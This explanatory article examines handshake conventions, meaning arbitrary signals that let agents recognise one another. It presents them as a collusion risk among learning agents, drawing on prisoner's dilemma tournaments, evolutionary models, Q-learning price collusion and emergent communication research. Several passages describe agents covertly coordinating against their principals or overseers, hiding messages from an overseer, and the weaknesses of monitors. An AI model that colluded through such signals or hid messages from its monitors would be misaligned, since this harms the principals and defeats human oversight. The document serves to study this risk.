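# Emergent handshake conventions between learning agents as a collusion risk

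## What is a handshake convention, and when is it collusion?

A handshake convention is an arbitrary signal that agents use to recognise one another. They cooperate with agents that give the signal and treat everyone else differently. Almost anything can serve as the signal, such as an odd opening move or a price that ends in a particular digit. The agents can be people or computer programs. The worry in AI safety is that two learning programs might settle on such a signal during training, without anyone having asked for it, and then cooperate against the people they work for or the people who monitor them.

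One well-documented early case involved no learning. In 2004, a team of five researchers at the University of Southampton won a competition between game-playing programs. They entered a large number of programs, each of which opened every game with a prearranged sequence of moves and checked whether its opponent was doing the same. The University of Southampton (2004) announced the winning entry as a way for computer agents to "recognise and collude with one another". The programs clearly recognised one another, but whether they colluded is debatable.

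### The game and the Southampton entries

The competition recreated two famous tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had organised. The game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated two-player game in which each round tempts both players to defect although both gain from mutual cooperation. The players choose simultaneously, and these are their points, with the row player's first:

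| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting always scores more than cooperating. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Repetition changes the incentives, because a player can punish a defection in the next round. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both of Axelrod's tournaments on that principle.

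The organisers of the 2004 tournament added noise, so that a move sometimes came out as its opposite, and invited researchers to enter more than one program. Noise hurts tit-for-tat because one accidental defection starts a run of retaliation between two players that would otherwise have kept cooperating. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* how a team can avoid this problem, using the Southampton design. Each program carried a binary code word, 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect, and played it out at the start of every game whatever the opponent did. When an ordinary member met another whose opening matched the team's code, it cooperated from then on and did not retaliate for an occasional accidental defection. If the opponent's opening did not match, it defected for the rest of the game.

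Each team had one leader program with its own code word, and the ordinary members were there to help it finish first. When they recognised the leader, they kept cooperating while it defected, so it scored 5 points a round and they scored nothing. The winning leader played tit-for-tat against strangers.

Noise could also corrupt the signal. If one move in ten goes wrong, the chance that two players both get through seven moves without an error is 0.9 to the power 14, or about 23%. The team therefore used a Hamming code, an error-correcting code that spreads a four-bit code word over seven moves so that the receiver can correct any single mistake. That raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72%. But four bits allow only sixteen code words, and the team used two of them, so a stranger's opening would decode to one of the team's words about one time in eight.

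Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs, 112 of the 223 in the field. Rogers and colleagues put the winner's lead over the next competitor at 13%. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, two rival entrants from Graz, reproduces the table for the standard league, which had no noise. Southampton's programs came first, second and third there, and the winner scored 117,057 points against 100,611 for the best outsider, a margin of 16%. The 13% probably belongs to the noisy league. Having many programs clearly helped. Slany and Kienreich had tried to enter more than 10,000 clones in support of one program, but the organisers admitted only one clone. They calculate that a hundred extra supporters would have put their own leader 43% ahead of Southampton's. But a handshake can win with less than half the field. In 2005, under a cap of 20 programs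 per institution, Southampton won the noisy league again, by 5%, and a Graz leader with 20 supporters won the standard league.

### The three parts, and why the signal is arbitrary

The Southampton design shows the three parts of any handshake: a signal, its recognition, and cooperation conditional on that recognition. The condition separates a handshake from ordinary good behaviour. A program that cooperates with everybody may also open with a distinctive sequence, but it cooperates whatever sequence the other program plays.

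Players can signal without a separate channel. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) studies collusion in the same game through what it terms implicit communication, in which players signal through the same actions that earn them points. This involves a sacrifice, because a player cannot choose the moves in its code word for their score.

The philosopher David Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, analysed choices like that of one sequence over another, and *Convention for One* (2026) still describes his analysis as arguably the received view. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people want to match their behaviour and have several ways of doing so. In a standard example, some groups greet each other by shaking hands and others by bowing, and either works as long as the group settles on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*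 (2007) gives his full definition. A regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it and expects the others to; if their preferences over the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same; if each prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do; and if they would have had the same preference for conforming to some incompatible regularity, had that one been established. All this must be common knowledge among them. Conventions are arbitrary because the definition requires such an alternative.

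A code word fits this well. If every teammate opens with a particular sequence, each does best to open with it too, and a different sequence would have served had they all adopted it. The cooperation that follows fits much less well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the prisoner's dilemma has no coordination equilibrium: when both players cooperate in a single round, either could gain by defecting. Lewis therefore accounts for the choice of signal, and something else has to account for the willingness to cooperate once the signal has come. (The economist Robert Sugden would stretch the word further. He argues that tit-for-tat could itself become a convention among people who meet repeatedly.)

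Two later amendments to Lewis's definition suit computer programs better than his original. The first concerns his requirement of common knowledge, which is hard to apply to a program. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional because they could have learned another with comparable effort. On that view, one can ask whether a second training run would have produced a different signal, without having to determine what the program understands about alternatives.

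The other amendment treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree, as Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor have urged. Southampton's code words support this view. The team tested every candidate against familiar strategies and kept the two that best distinguished teammates from strangers. An opening of unbroken cooperation would have been a poor choice because tit-for-tat responds with the same sequence and would look like a teammate.

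Because the signals are arbitrary, agents can score much lower with partners trained separately from them (cross-play) than with copies of themselves or the partners they were trained with (self-play). For example, two teams might follow the Southampton plan with different seven-move code words, in a game of 200 rounds without noise. Two ordinary members of the same team would recognise each other and earn 3 points each in every one of the remaining 193 rounds, or 579 each in total. Ordinary members of different teams would both defect throughout those rounds and earn 193 points each. The programs are equally good at the game, so the gap comes only from their different code words.

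### What a handshake is not

A handshake conveys only that the sender belongs to the group. A hidden message conveys more, and agents may hide one in ordinary-looking text, which is known as steganography. The protocol that Slany and Kienreich wrote for their own team uses both. For the handshake, the leader and its supporters identify themselves with one move each, the leader by cooperating and the supporter by defecting. The leader's next two moves are the message, which encodes how many rounds pass before they must identify themselves again. Two defections mean 26 rounds, and two cooperations mean 8. An overseer who found only the handshake would have learned which agents were working together, but not what they were telling each other.

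Tacit price collusion can happen without a signal or recognition. Two sellers may keep their prices high because each has learned that its rival will match a price cut. Customers pay more, even though each seller would respond to any competitor in the same way. The most similar strategy in the tournament is tit-for-tat, which cooperates based on what the opponent does, regardless of who the opponent is. The sellers would be using a handshake if they first tried an odd price to find out whether the other was a partner, and undercut everyone who failed to answer.

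Many handshakes are harmless. For example, computers opening a secure connection exchange agreed messages to establish who is at the other end, under published standards that their owners have chosen to use. This exchange has all three parts of a handshake convention, but it differs from collusion in the position of the people affected.

### Who is harmed, and who was told

Cooperation between agents is collusion when it harms a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for), an overseer (the person or organisation responsible for how the agents behave) or a third party, and those parties did not approve it. In practice, one asks who is harmed and who was told, because people cannot consent to an arrangement they don't know about, although telling them is not quite the same as getting their consent.

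A team like Southampton's lowered other strategies' scores in noisy tournaments run by Rogers and colleagues. Eighteen stock strategies played first alone and then with a team of five added, which used a stronger code than Southampton's 2004 entry. With the team present, the average score of the best of the eighteen, a more graduated version of tit-for-tat, fell from 2.410 points a round to 2.218. The strategy that always cooperates lost somewhat more, falling from 2.043 to 1.820.

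The organisers, however, had invited multiple entries and stated in the call for participation that cooperating strategies could take part. Rivals did not have Southampton's code words, but they could have known that teams would enter, and some entered teams of their own. By the test above, this looks more like a permitted team tactic with a secret password than like collusion, despite what the university's announcement said.

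Slany and Kienreich went further. Besides their open entries, they submitted programs under the name of an invented person, Constantin Ionescu. These programs cooperated with their main team, and the organisers apparently never noticed the connection. That comes much closer to collusion, since the organisers did not know which programs were working together. The 2005 event also had a league for single programs only, where the same Southampton handshake would have broken the rules.

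Contract bridge, a card game for two pairs, has detailed rules for drawing this line. Partners may agree that a bid has a special meaning, and often do. *Partnership Understandings*, the Polish federation (PZBS) text of Law 40, requires each pair to disclose such understandings to its opponents, and the score can be adjusted if a failure to disclose harms the other side. The duty extends to understandings the partners never discussed. If a player repeatedly departs from the announced system, the habit becomes an implicit agreement that the pair must disclose. Players already know who their partner is, so these bids are messages with content and not handshakes, but the disclosure rule applies to handshakes too.

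Bridge's rules on secret signals used to target prearranged communication. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) read the older wording as requiring both a method arranged beforehand and its actual use. The newer text in Queensland Bridge Association's *Law 73* (2024), which also includes Law 89, lets officials treat a statistically significant correlation between a player's manner and the cards in that player's hand as grounds for finding wrongdoing, whatever the partner did with the information. This change matters for learning agents because they may develop a shared signal through training without arranging anything, and a rule that requires a prior arrangement would miss them.

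Suppose a company's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent come to recognise each other by a quirk of phrasing, and the purchasing agent then accepts higher prices than it would from an agent it didn't recognise. The injured principal is the company, which hasn't been told about the arrangement. If an agent is supposed to check another's work but a signal makes it let errors pass, the injured party is the overseer.

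### Two measures of a monitor

Overseers usually watch agents through a monitor, a program or model that flags suspicious behaviour. Its false-positive rate is the share of innocent agents or episodes that it flags. Suppose a monitor has obtained the two Hamming code words of a single team and flags every program whose opening decodes to either. If innocent programs' openings are spread evenly over the sixteen possible words, it flags one in eight of them, a false-positive rate of 12.5%. If one move in ten goes wrong, it catches 85% of the real members. When members are rare, most of its alarms are false. In a field of 223 programs with five members, it would raise about four correct alarms and 27 false ones.

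Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often summarise their performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the monitor scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the score is the number of opening moves, out of seven, that match a team's code. Two members score 7 and 5, and two strangers score 6 and 3. There are four ways to pair a member with a stranger, and the member scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. The overseer must still choose a threshold. To catch both members here, the monitor must flag every score of 5 or more, which also flags one of the strangers.

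## Why cooperate only with those who give the signal?

An agent that cooperates with everyone does badly among defectors. With the payoffs of the 2004 tournament, it earns 0 from each defector it meets, while the defectors earn 1 from one another and 5 from it. An agent that cooperates only after a signal avoids most of this loss. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson used this idea to show how cooperation can start in a population where everyone defects. In his evolutionary setting, strategies that earn more leave more copies.

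### Robson's mutants

Suppose the members of a large population meet at random and play a single round. They all defect, so they all earn 1. Then a few mutants appear. They give a signal that nobody else gives, cooperate with anyone who gives it back, and defect against the rest. If mutants make up a share e of the population, a mutant meets another mutant with probability e and earns 3. Otherwise it earns 1. Its average is

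3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e.

The defectors still earn 1, because the mutants defect against them. Mutants therefore earn more on average than defectors, however few there are, provided they sometimes meet each other. A lone mutant earns 1 like everyone else, so it can survive by luck until a second one appears.

A signal that lowers the sender's payoff makes it harder for mutants to get started. If the signal takes away c points per meeting, a mutant earns 1 + 2e − c, which is more than 1 only if e is greater than c/2. With a loss of 0.1 points, mutants must already be more than 5% of the population before signalling gives them an advantage. Code words spelled out in moves, like Southampton's, also lower the sender's payoff.

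Robson meant the argument to apply to any game with several stable outcomes, some with higher payoffs than others. In one version of the stag hunt, for example, two cooperators earn 5 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0. A population of defectors can get stuck earning 1 each, because a lone cooperator would earn 0. Mutants that cooperate only with those who give the signal can move the population to cooperation. Nobody gains by faking the signal, because a faker who meets an honest signaller earns 3, while another honest signaller would earn 5. In the prisoner's dilemma, faking is profitable because the faker would earn 5 and the honest signaller 3.

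### Imitators and the cycle they start

An imitator gives the signal and then defects. The table shows what each type earns from a single meeting, before subtracting any payoff lost by signalling.

| | Meets defector | Meets signaller | Meets imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signaller | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Imitator | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The first imitators earn 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e, while signallers earn 1 + 2e, so the imitators spread. Once imitators make up a share i of the population, the signallers' average drops to 1 + 2e − i. When imitators outnumber signallers by more than two to one, signallers earn less than defectors who never signal. Robson therefore concluded that cooperation in the one-shot dilemma could be "temporarily but not permanently attained".

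Cooperation can come back, however. When everyone gives the old signal and defects, the signal no longer distinguishes anyone, and mutants that cooperate only with those who give a new signal can spread. They may even have an easier start than the first mutants did. If both signals reduce payoff by the same amount, a mutant that swaps one for the other has no extra loss to make up.

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, a 1999 working paper, Wiseman and Yilankaya analyzed such a cycle when signaling reduces the sender's payoff. They found that cooperation occurs half the time on average in the limit as mutations become ever rarer. In the version published under the same title in 2001, they claim only that it occurs "a positive fraction of the time", which is the safer result to rely on. They also simulated populations in which mutations were not vanishingly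 rare, and found that cooperation could last for long periods. Cooperation was generally more successful when its mutual payoff was much higher than that of mutual defection and when cheating a cooperator brought little extra. To their surprise, a larger reward for cheating raised the level of cooperation in some cases.

Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, modelled a finite population whose signals initially had no meaning, and found that cooperators did better when more signals were available. Presumably, extra signals let cooperators switch to a new one once defectors have learned to exploit the old one.

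A single free signal is unlikely to sustain cooperation. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) let signallers compete with imitators, silent defectors and agents that signal and always cooperate. When anyone could meet anyone and payoffs strongly affected who got copied, the imitators took over. If conditional behaviour and faking slightly reduced an agent's payoff, to account for the extra reasoning, silent defectors won instead. Cooperation survived on a grid, where agents met only their neighbours and cooperators could cluster. A follow-up by Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, allowed all eight combinations of signal and response, and cooperation still failed when anyone could meet anyone. The successes on networks came in fairly mild dilemmas. On a scale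 where mutual cooperation scores 1 and mutual defection 0, cheating a cooperator gained at most 0.3 extra in those simulations, compared with 1 extra under the tournament's payoffs.

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, used the tournament's payoffs and got a more hopeful result with 100 signals. In a fully mixed population of 1,800 agents, cooperation persisted, though defection stayed more common and in most meetings one side exploited the other. Each signal spread while it attracted cooperation, then drew exploiters and lost its value. To find out why cooperation persisted, the researchers built a simpler model that tracked only how common each signal was and how often agents cooperated with it. Cooperation collapsed in that model, and returned when they added a bonus for rare signals. Because they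 put the bonus in by hand, this shows that protection for rare signals is enough to explain the result, but not that it is the only possible explanation. The explanation fits Robson's logic, in which a signal is most useful before defectors have learned to copy it.

### How repetition protects a signal

Imitators do much worse if they have to face the same partner again. Suppose two agents exchange the signal once and then play n rounds, and an honest signaller defects for good after its partner's first defection. Each agent in a faithful pair scores 3n points. An imitator that defects from the start scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other n − 1, for a total of n + 4. Both strategies score 6 points over two rounds, and the faithful one scores more over three or more. In the 193 rounds that followed Southampton's seven-move code word, a faithful agent would have scored 579 points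 and an imitator 197.

This calculation covers only an imitator that cheats at once. If both sides know when the game ends, a smarter imitator cooperates until the last round and defects there, earning 3n + 2. A partner that expects this would do better to defect a round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This reasoning doesn't work if neither side knows which round is the last. If the game continues after each round with probability p, faithful partners expect 3/(1 − p) points each, and an imitator that cheats at once expects 5 + p/(1 − p). Staying faithful earns more when p is above one half, which means an expected length of more than two rounds.

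Repeated play also protects only agents that punish defection. Southampton's ordinary programs never punished their leader, so a rival that had learned the leader's code word could have earned 965 points against each of them over 193 noise-free rounds. Secrecy protected the code word instead. Punishment also works only if the cheat stays with the same partner. An imitator that can find a new partner after each defection is back in the one-shot game, earning 5 points every time.

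Experiments with people fit this picture. According to Song, Shen and Han's summary, talking before a one-shot game among strangers raises cooperation at first, but the effect often fades. It tends to last when the same people play repeatedly. Robson suggested that his argument made the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated dilemma. As in the stag hunt, cooperation in the repeated game can be stable once it is common, so the signal only has to get it started.

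### When no signal is needed

Repeated play can sometimes get cooperation started without a signal. In an n-round game against a defector, a tit-for-tat player loses one point in the first round and then defects too, for a total of n − 1. Against another tit-for-tat player, it earns 3n. A defector earns n + 4 against a tit-for-tat player and n against another defector. In a population otherwise made up of defectors, tit-for-tat therefore does better on average once its share exceeds 1/(2n − 3), which is one player in 17 for ten-round games and one in 397 for 200-round games. A free signal would remove even this small threshold, but spelling out a code word in moves loses points. In long games, then, agents have little need of a handshake merely to cooperate. Southampton's programs needed one to direct points to a particular teammate.

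Two learning programs that both start out always defecting can also learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves this for Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes the other one. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the sum of the payoff it just received and γ times the best estimate for the situation it is now in. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future payoffs get.

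Here the situation is what the two players did in the previous round, so the table has eight entries. Bertrand and colleagues studied self-play in its strictest form, where both players use the same table to choose their moves. The players learn a strategy called Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if their moves differed.

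Pavlov can sustain itself only if the players are patient enough. If one of two cooperating Pavlov players defects, it gains the temptation payoff now. Both then defect for one round, and after that they cooperate again. Cheating costs one round of mutual cooperation, so it fails to pay when

γ > (temptation − mutual cooperation) / (mutual cooperation − mutual defection).

With the tournament's payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. γ cannot exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the standard version of the game. If the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 4, γ must be greater than one half.

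The following example uses that milder game with γ = 0.6 and no random exploration. Mutual defection for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, and mutual cooperation for ever is worth 7.5. Suppose the table starts with these estimates, and that defection also looks better after a round in which the moves differed:

| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4.0 | 4.5 |
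| Both cooperated | 6.0 | 6.5 |

At first both players defect every time, because they estimate the value of defecting at 4.5 and the value of cooperating at 4.0. But they each earn only 1 a round, so their estimate for defecting falls towards its true value of 2.5. When it drops below 4.0, both players try cooperating in the same round.

That puts them in the second row of the table, where defecting still looks better, so they defect, return to the first row, cooperate, and keep alternating. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 6.5 towards 4.375, its value under this alternation. Once it drops below 6.0, the players cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. The estimate for doing so then climbs towards 7.5, and they keep cooperating.

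The starting estimates have to be optimistic, but within limits. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below 4.375, the falling estimate would never have reached it and the players would have alternated forever. Bertrand and colleagues found that the players did not reach Pavlov when any one of their conditions on the starting values failed. They suggest training the learner with purely random moves first as a practical way to get suitable values.

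With exploration switched on, the guarantee is only that the players very probably reach either Pavlov or the alternating strategy, provided ε and the learning steps are small enough. This is weaker than a guarantee of lasting cooperation. In simulations with ε at 0.2, cooperation never emerged. The researchers also replaced the table with a small neural network, which they trained against a random player and then against itself. It reached Pavlov after roughly 6,000 iterations.

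The shared table is important to the proof because it ensures that both players first try cooperation in the same round. With separate tables, one player would probably try it first, earn nothing from a partner that was still defecting, and lower its estimate of the value of cooperation. Like the signal in Robson's model, the shared table ensures that a cooperator meets another cooperator. Pavlov itself does not recognise its partner, and against a player that always defects, it cooperates every other round and is exploited each time.

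Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, instead gave each player its own table. They also held exploration constant, so the players never stopped switching strategies, but they could still spend most of their time on cooperative ones. Meylahn and Schäfer predicted when this would happen by comparing how strongly the players preferred their best action under Pavlov and under constant defection, since random fluctuations overturn a weak preference more easily. Their rule matched the simulations well, although they derived it from an idealised version of the learning process.

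Agents could also cooperate without a signal if they could see how similar their strategies were. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) contrasts this with cooperation based on tags, which are labels unrelated to how an agent behaves. Tags cannot support a cooperative equilibrium between two players in a single round, because either player can keep the tag and defect. Similarity of strategy can support one because an agent that switches to defection becomes less similar to the other.

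### Pricing algorithms

Bertrand and colleagues set out to explain a finding from economics. In 2020, Emilio Calvano, one of those colleagues, and three other economists let two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices, based only on what both had charged in the previous period. Both ended up charging well above the competitive price. When the economists forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, the rival cut its price too, and then both raised their prices again. Calvano and his co-authors interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, which a human cartel might use to keep its members from undercutting each other.

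Later work confirms the high prices but casts doubt on the punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.668. A forced price cut produced the familiar pattern in almost every pair, but so did a forced price increase in 960 of them, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. A cartel would have little reason to punish a member for raising its price. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices from any starting point. The researchers then froze each program and calculated the most profitable way to cheat it. A one-period undercut usually lost money, but the best strategy raised the cheat's profit by 17.5% on average, and the programs had not learned to use it.

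Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen programs with partners from other training runs, and the average on the price scale fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Each original pair had settled into its own pattern of prices, and patterns from different pairs didn't fit together, which explains the fall more simply than the idea that the original partners had recognised one another. They found no sign that a program checked who its partner was before deciding how to behave. The original pairs' customers would still have paid too much, so the coordination was harmful even without a handshake.

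The practical risk depends partly on how long such learning takes. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables, reaches high prices faster than Q-learning but could still need 50,000 periods, or nearly six years if prices change hourly. Sellers can avoid that wait by training in simulation. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), every participant had access to the same algorithm, already trained through self-play. Competitors that buy the same finished product from one vendor would be in a similar position. Each program would face a copy of itself, so the mismatch between separately trained partners would not arise.

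There is less evidence from real markets. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, in which adopting algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. This is consistent with collusion between the algorithms, but it is impossible to tell from margins alone whether the programs punished one another, recognised one another or merely settled at a high price.

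## How do learning agents give meaning to an arbitrary signal?

Robson's mutants start with both a signal and a matching response. Learning agents have to acquire both, but a sender gains nothing from a signal until another agent responds to it, and responding is useless unless the signal carries information. David Lewis, whose definition of convention fits the choice of a code word, also devised a game that isolates this problem.

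### The Lewis signalling game

One player, the sender, sees which of several states the world is in and sends one of a fixed set of signals. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an action. Each state has exactly one right action. Both players score 1 if the action is right and 0 if it is wrong, so their interests coincide completely.

With three states and the signals A, B and C, one perfect code uses A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3. Any reshuffling of the letters works equally well, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes. Skyrms (2008) explains in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that a signal's meaning depends only on which of these codes the players have settled into. Perfect codes are rare. Each player has 27 strategies, which makes 729 pairs, and only six succeed every time. *The Correction Game* gives the general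 formula for n states, which is n! perfect codes among n²ⁿ pairs of strategies. For eight states, that is 40,320 out of about 280 trillion.

Agents can find a convention by simple trial and error. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, model this learning as draws from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for every signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for every action. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and does what it indicates. Both then put their balls back, and only after a success does each add another of the same kind.

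At the start, no code is favoured and the receiver is right one time in three. Suppose that state 1 comes up first, and by chance the sender draws B and the receiver draws action 1. Each adds a ball matching its draw. The next time state 1 comes up, the sender gives B with probability 2/4, and the receiver answers B with action 1 with probability 2/4. The chance of succeeding through B is now 1/4, up from 1/9. Signals A and C contribute 1/12 each, so the total chance of success in state 1 has risen from 1/3 to 5/12.

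B has meanwhile become a slightly worse signal for state 2. Its chance of success there has dropped from 1/9 to 1/12, while A and C remain at 1/9 each. The next success in state 2 is therefore more likely to involve A or C, and that success will strengthen a different pairing. If the sender had drawn A in the first round, A would have gained the same advantage. The urns start out the same for every signal, so each of the six perfect codes is equally likely to emerge, and the early draws determine which one does.

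The players can also get stuck with an imperfect code. They almost certainly reach a perfect one when there are two equally likely states, but with three, they may end up using signals A and B for state 1 and C for states 2 and 3. The receiver then has to guess whenever it sees C, so the pair succeeds only two-thirds of the time. Hu and colleagues proved that such imperfect codes emerge with positive probability. In simulations cited in *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), about 9% of runs with three states missed a perfect code, as did 21% with four and 59% with eight. Skyrms notes that if one state is much more common than the other, the receiver may ignore the signals and always act as if the common state holds.

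These failures depend on the learning rule. People in experiments seem to keep a choice that works and change it only after several failures in a row. *The efficacy of human learning* proves that players who follow this rule eventually reach a perfect code with probability 1, for any number of states.

### Neural networks learn to communicate

Urn learners need a separate urn for every situation, which is impractical except in very small problems. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) used neural networks instead. One of its tasks came from a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden picks a prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner can flip the switch or leave it alone, and he can also announce that every prisoner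 has visited the room. The group scores 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong.

The researchers compared two ways of learning. In the first, the agents treated a message as just another action and learned from the score whether it had been worth sending. In the second, the agents' networks were connected directly during training, so the sender could use the receiver's errors to adjust its message. After training, the agents could communicate only through the switch. With three prisoners, both methods found the best possible strategy within 5,000 episodes. In one solution, the position of the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited.

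With four prisoners, agents that had separate networks and learned only from the score did no better than agents with no switch. Foerster and colleagues explain that a useful message earns nothing until the receiver interprets it correctly, and by then the sender may have stopped sending it. Agents that shared a single network learned faster, and adding the direct connection worked best. Training copies of one model together would similarly make a shared code easier to learn.

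### Cheap talk and shared interest

The prisoners all wanted the same outcome, but agents that negotiate usually want different ones. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this matters. Two agents had to divide a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had private values for the items, from 0 to 10 apiece. They took turns making offers, and either could accept the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The researchers varied the limit at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit the first player could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

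The agents could also exchange strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. These were "cheap talk", meaning that sending them did not lower the sender's score or commit it to anything. In some runs the agents could see each other's offers, and in others they had only the symbols or nothing. Even a hidden offer determined the division if the other agent accepted it. Self-interested agents learned from their own score, while prosocial agents learned from the sum of both scores. The table shows the joint score as a share of the highest possible, averaged over 20 training runs with different random seeds.

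| | Symbols only | Nothing visible | Symbols and offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Symbols alone did not help the self-interested agents, but they brought the prosocial ones close to a perfect score. The researchers suspect that prosocial agents did worse with both symbols and offers because learning got stuck on the offers, which had meaning from the start.

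Cao and colleagues then trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from their messages. Its accuracy was 20% when the messages were blank. With self-interested pairs, it reached only 21% for the first player's values and 25% for the second's, and most of these pairs' messages repeated a single symbol. With prosocial pairs, it reached 26% for the first player's values and 81% for the second's. The second player had become the speaker, and the first had learned to listen and make a suitable offer.

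An example with one cherry shows why the agents' interests matter. Suppose the cherry is worth 5 to the listener and either 2 or 8 to the speaker, and a certain symbol has come to mean "it is worth 8 to me". If the listener gives up the cherry whenever it sees the symbol, the cherry goes to whichever agent values it more. A prosocial speaker has a reason to be truthful, because using the symbol when the cherry is worth only 2 to it would lower the joint score from 5 to 2. A self-interested speaker would raise its own score from 0 to 2 by using the symbol in that case. It therefore learns to use the symbol every time, and the listener can no longer learn anything from the symbol. A self-interested listener had little reason to give up the cherry in the first place. Once listeners ignore the symbol, speakers have no reason to use it consistently either.

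A handshake loses its meaning in the same way when imitators use it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, describes similar failures of cheap talk among self-interested agents in other social dilemmas. But the agents in the negotiation study had no memory of earlier games. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated play would make cheap talk more credible, because a listener could punish a lie later, much as a signaller can punish an imitator.

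For collusion, the agents need to share an interest, but the companies they work for do not. In the earlier example, the purchasing agent and the sales agent work for companies with opposing interests on price. If training rewarded both agents for closing deals quickly, they would have a common goal that the purchasing company does not share, and a signal between them could keep its meaning even while it harmed that company.

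In a further experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten, some prosocial and some self-interested. A meaningful language emerged only when the agent was prosocial, half the community was prosocial, and the agents had no name tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents with tags needed the symbols less because they could recognise prosocial partners directly. Even without tags, different pairs used the symbols differently, although the same agent was in every pair. Tags also helped a self-interested agent exploit others. When it moved first, saw only offers and faced a community with one prosocial member, tags raised its score against that member from 0.81 to 0.96.

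### Signalling without listening

A message can reveal what its sender is about to do without changing how any other agent behaves. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where an agent changes its behaviour in response to another agent's messages.

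Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games with new random payoffs each round. Both agents saw the payoffs and exchanged messages before acting. The messages came to predict the senders' actions. In games with two actions per player, the mutual information between message and action, which is 0 when the two are unrelated, averaged 0.202. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The receivers could learn nothing from the senders' messages, yet the original messages still predicted the senders' actions almost as well, with mutual information of 0.198.

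The correlation came from the design of the networks. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, and those layers had already sorted the situations by which action to take. When the researchers gave actions and messages separate networks, the measure fell to 0.028. They also changed only the messages in the original agents' games. This made almost no difference to the other agent's choice in 89% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games, because the receivers could already get the information they needed from the payoffs.

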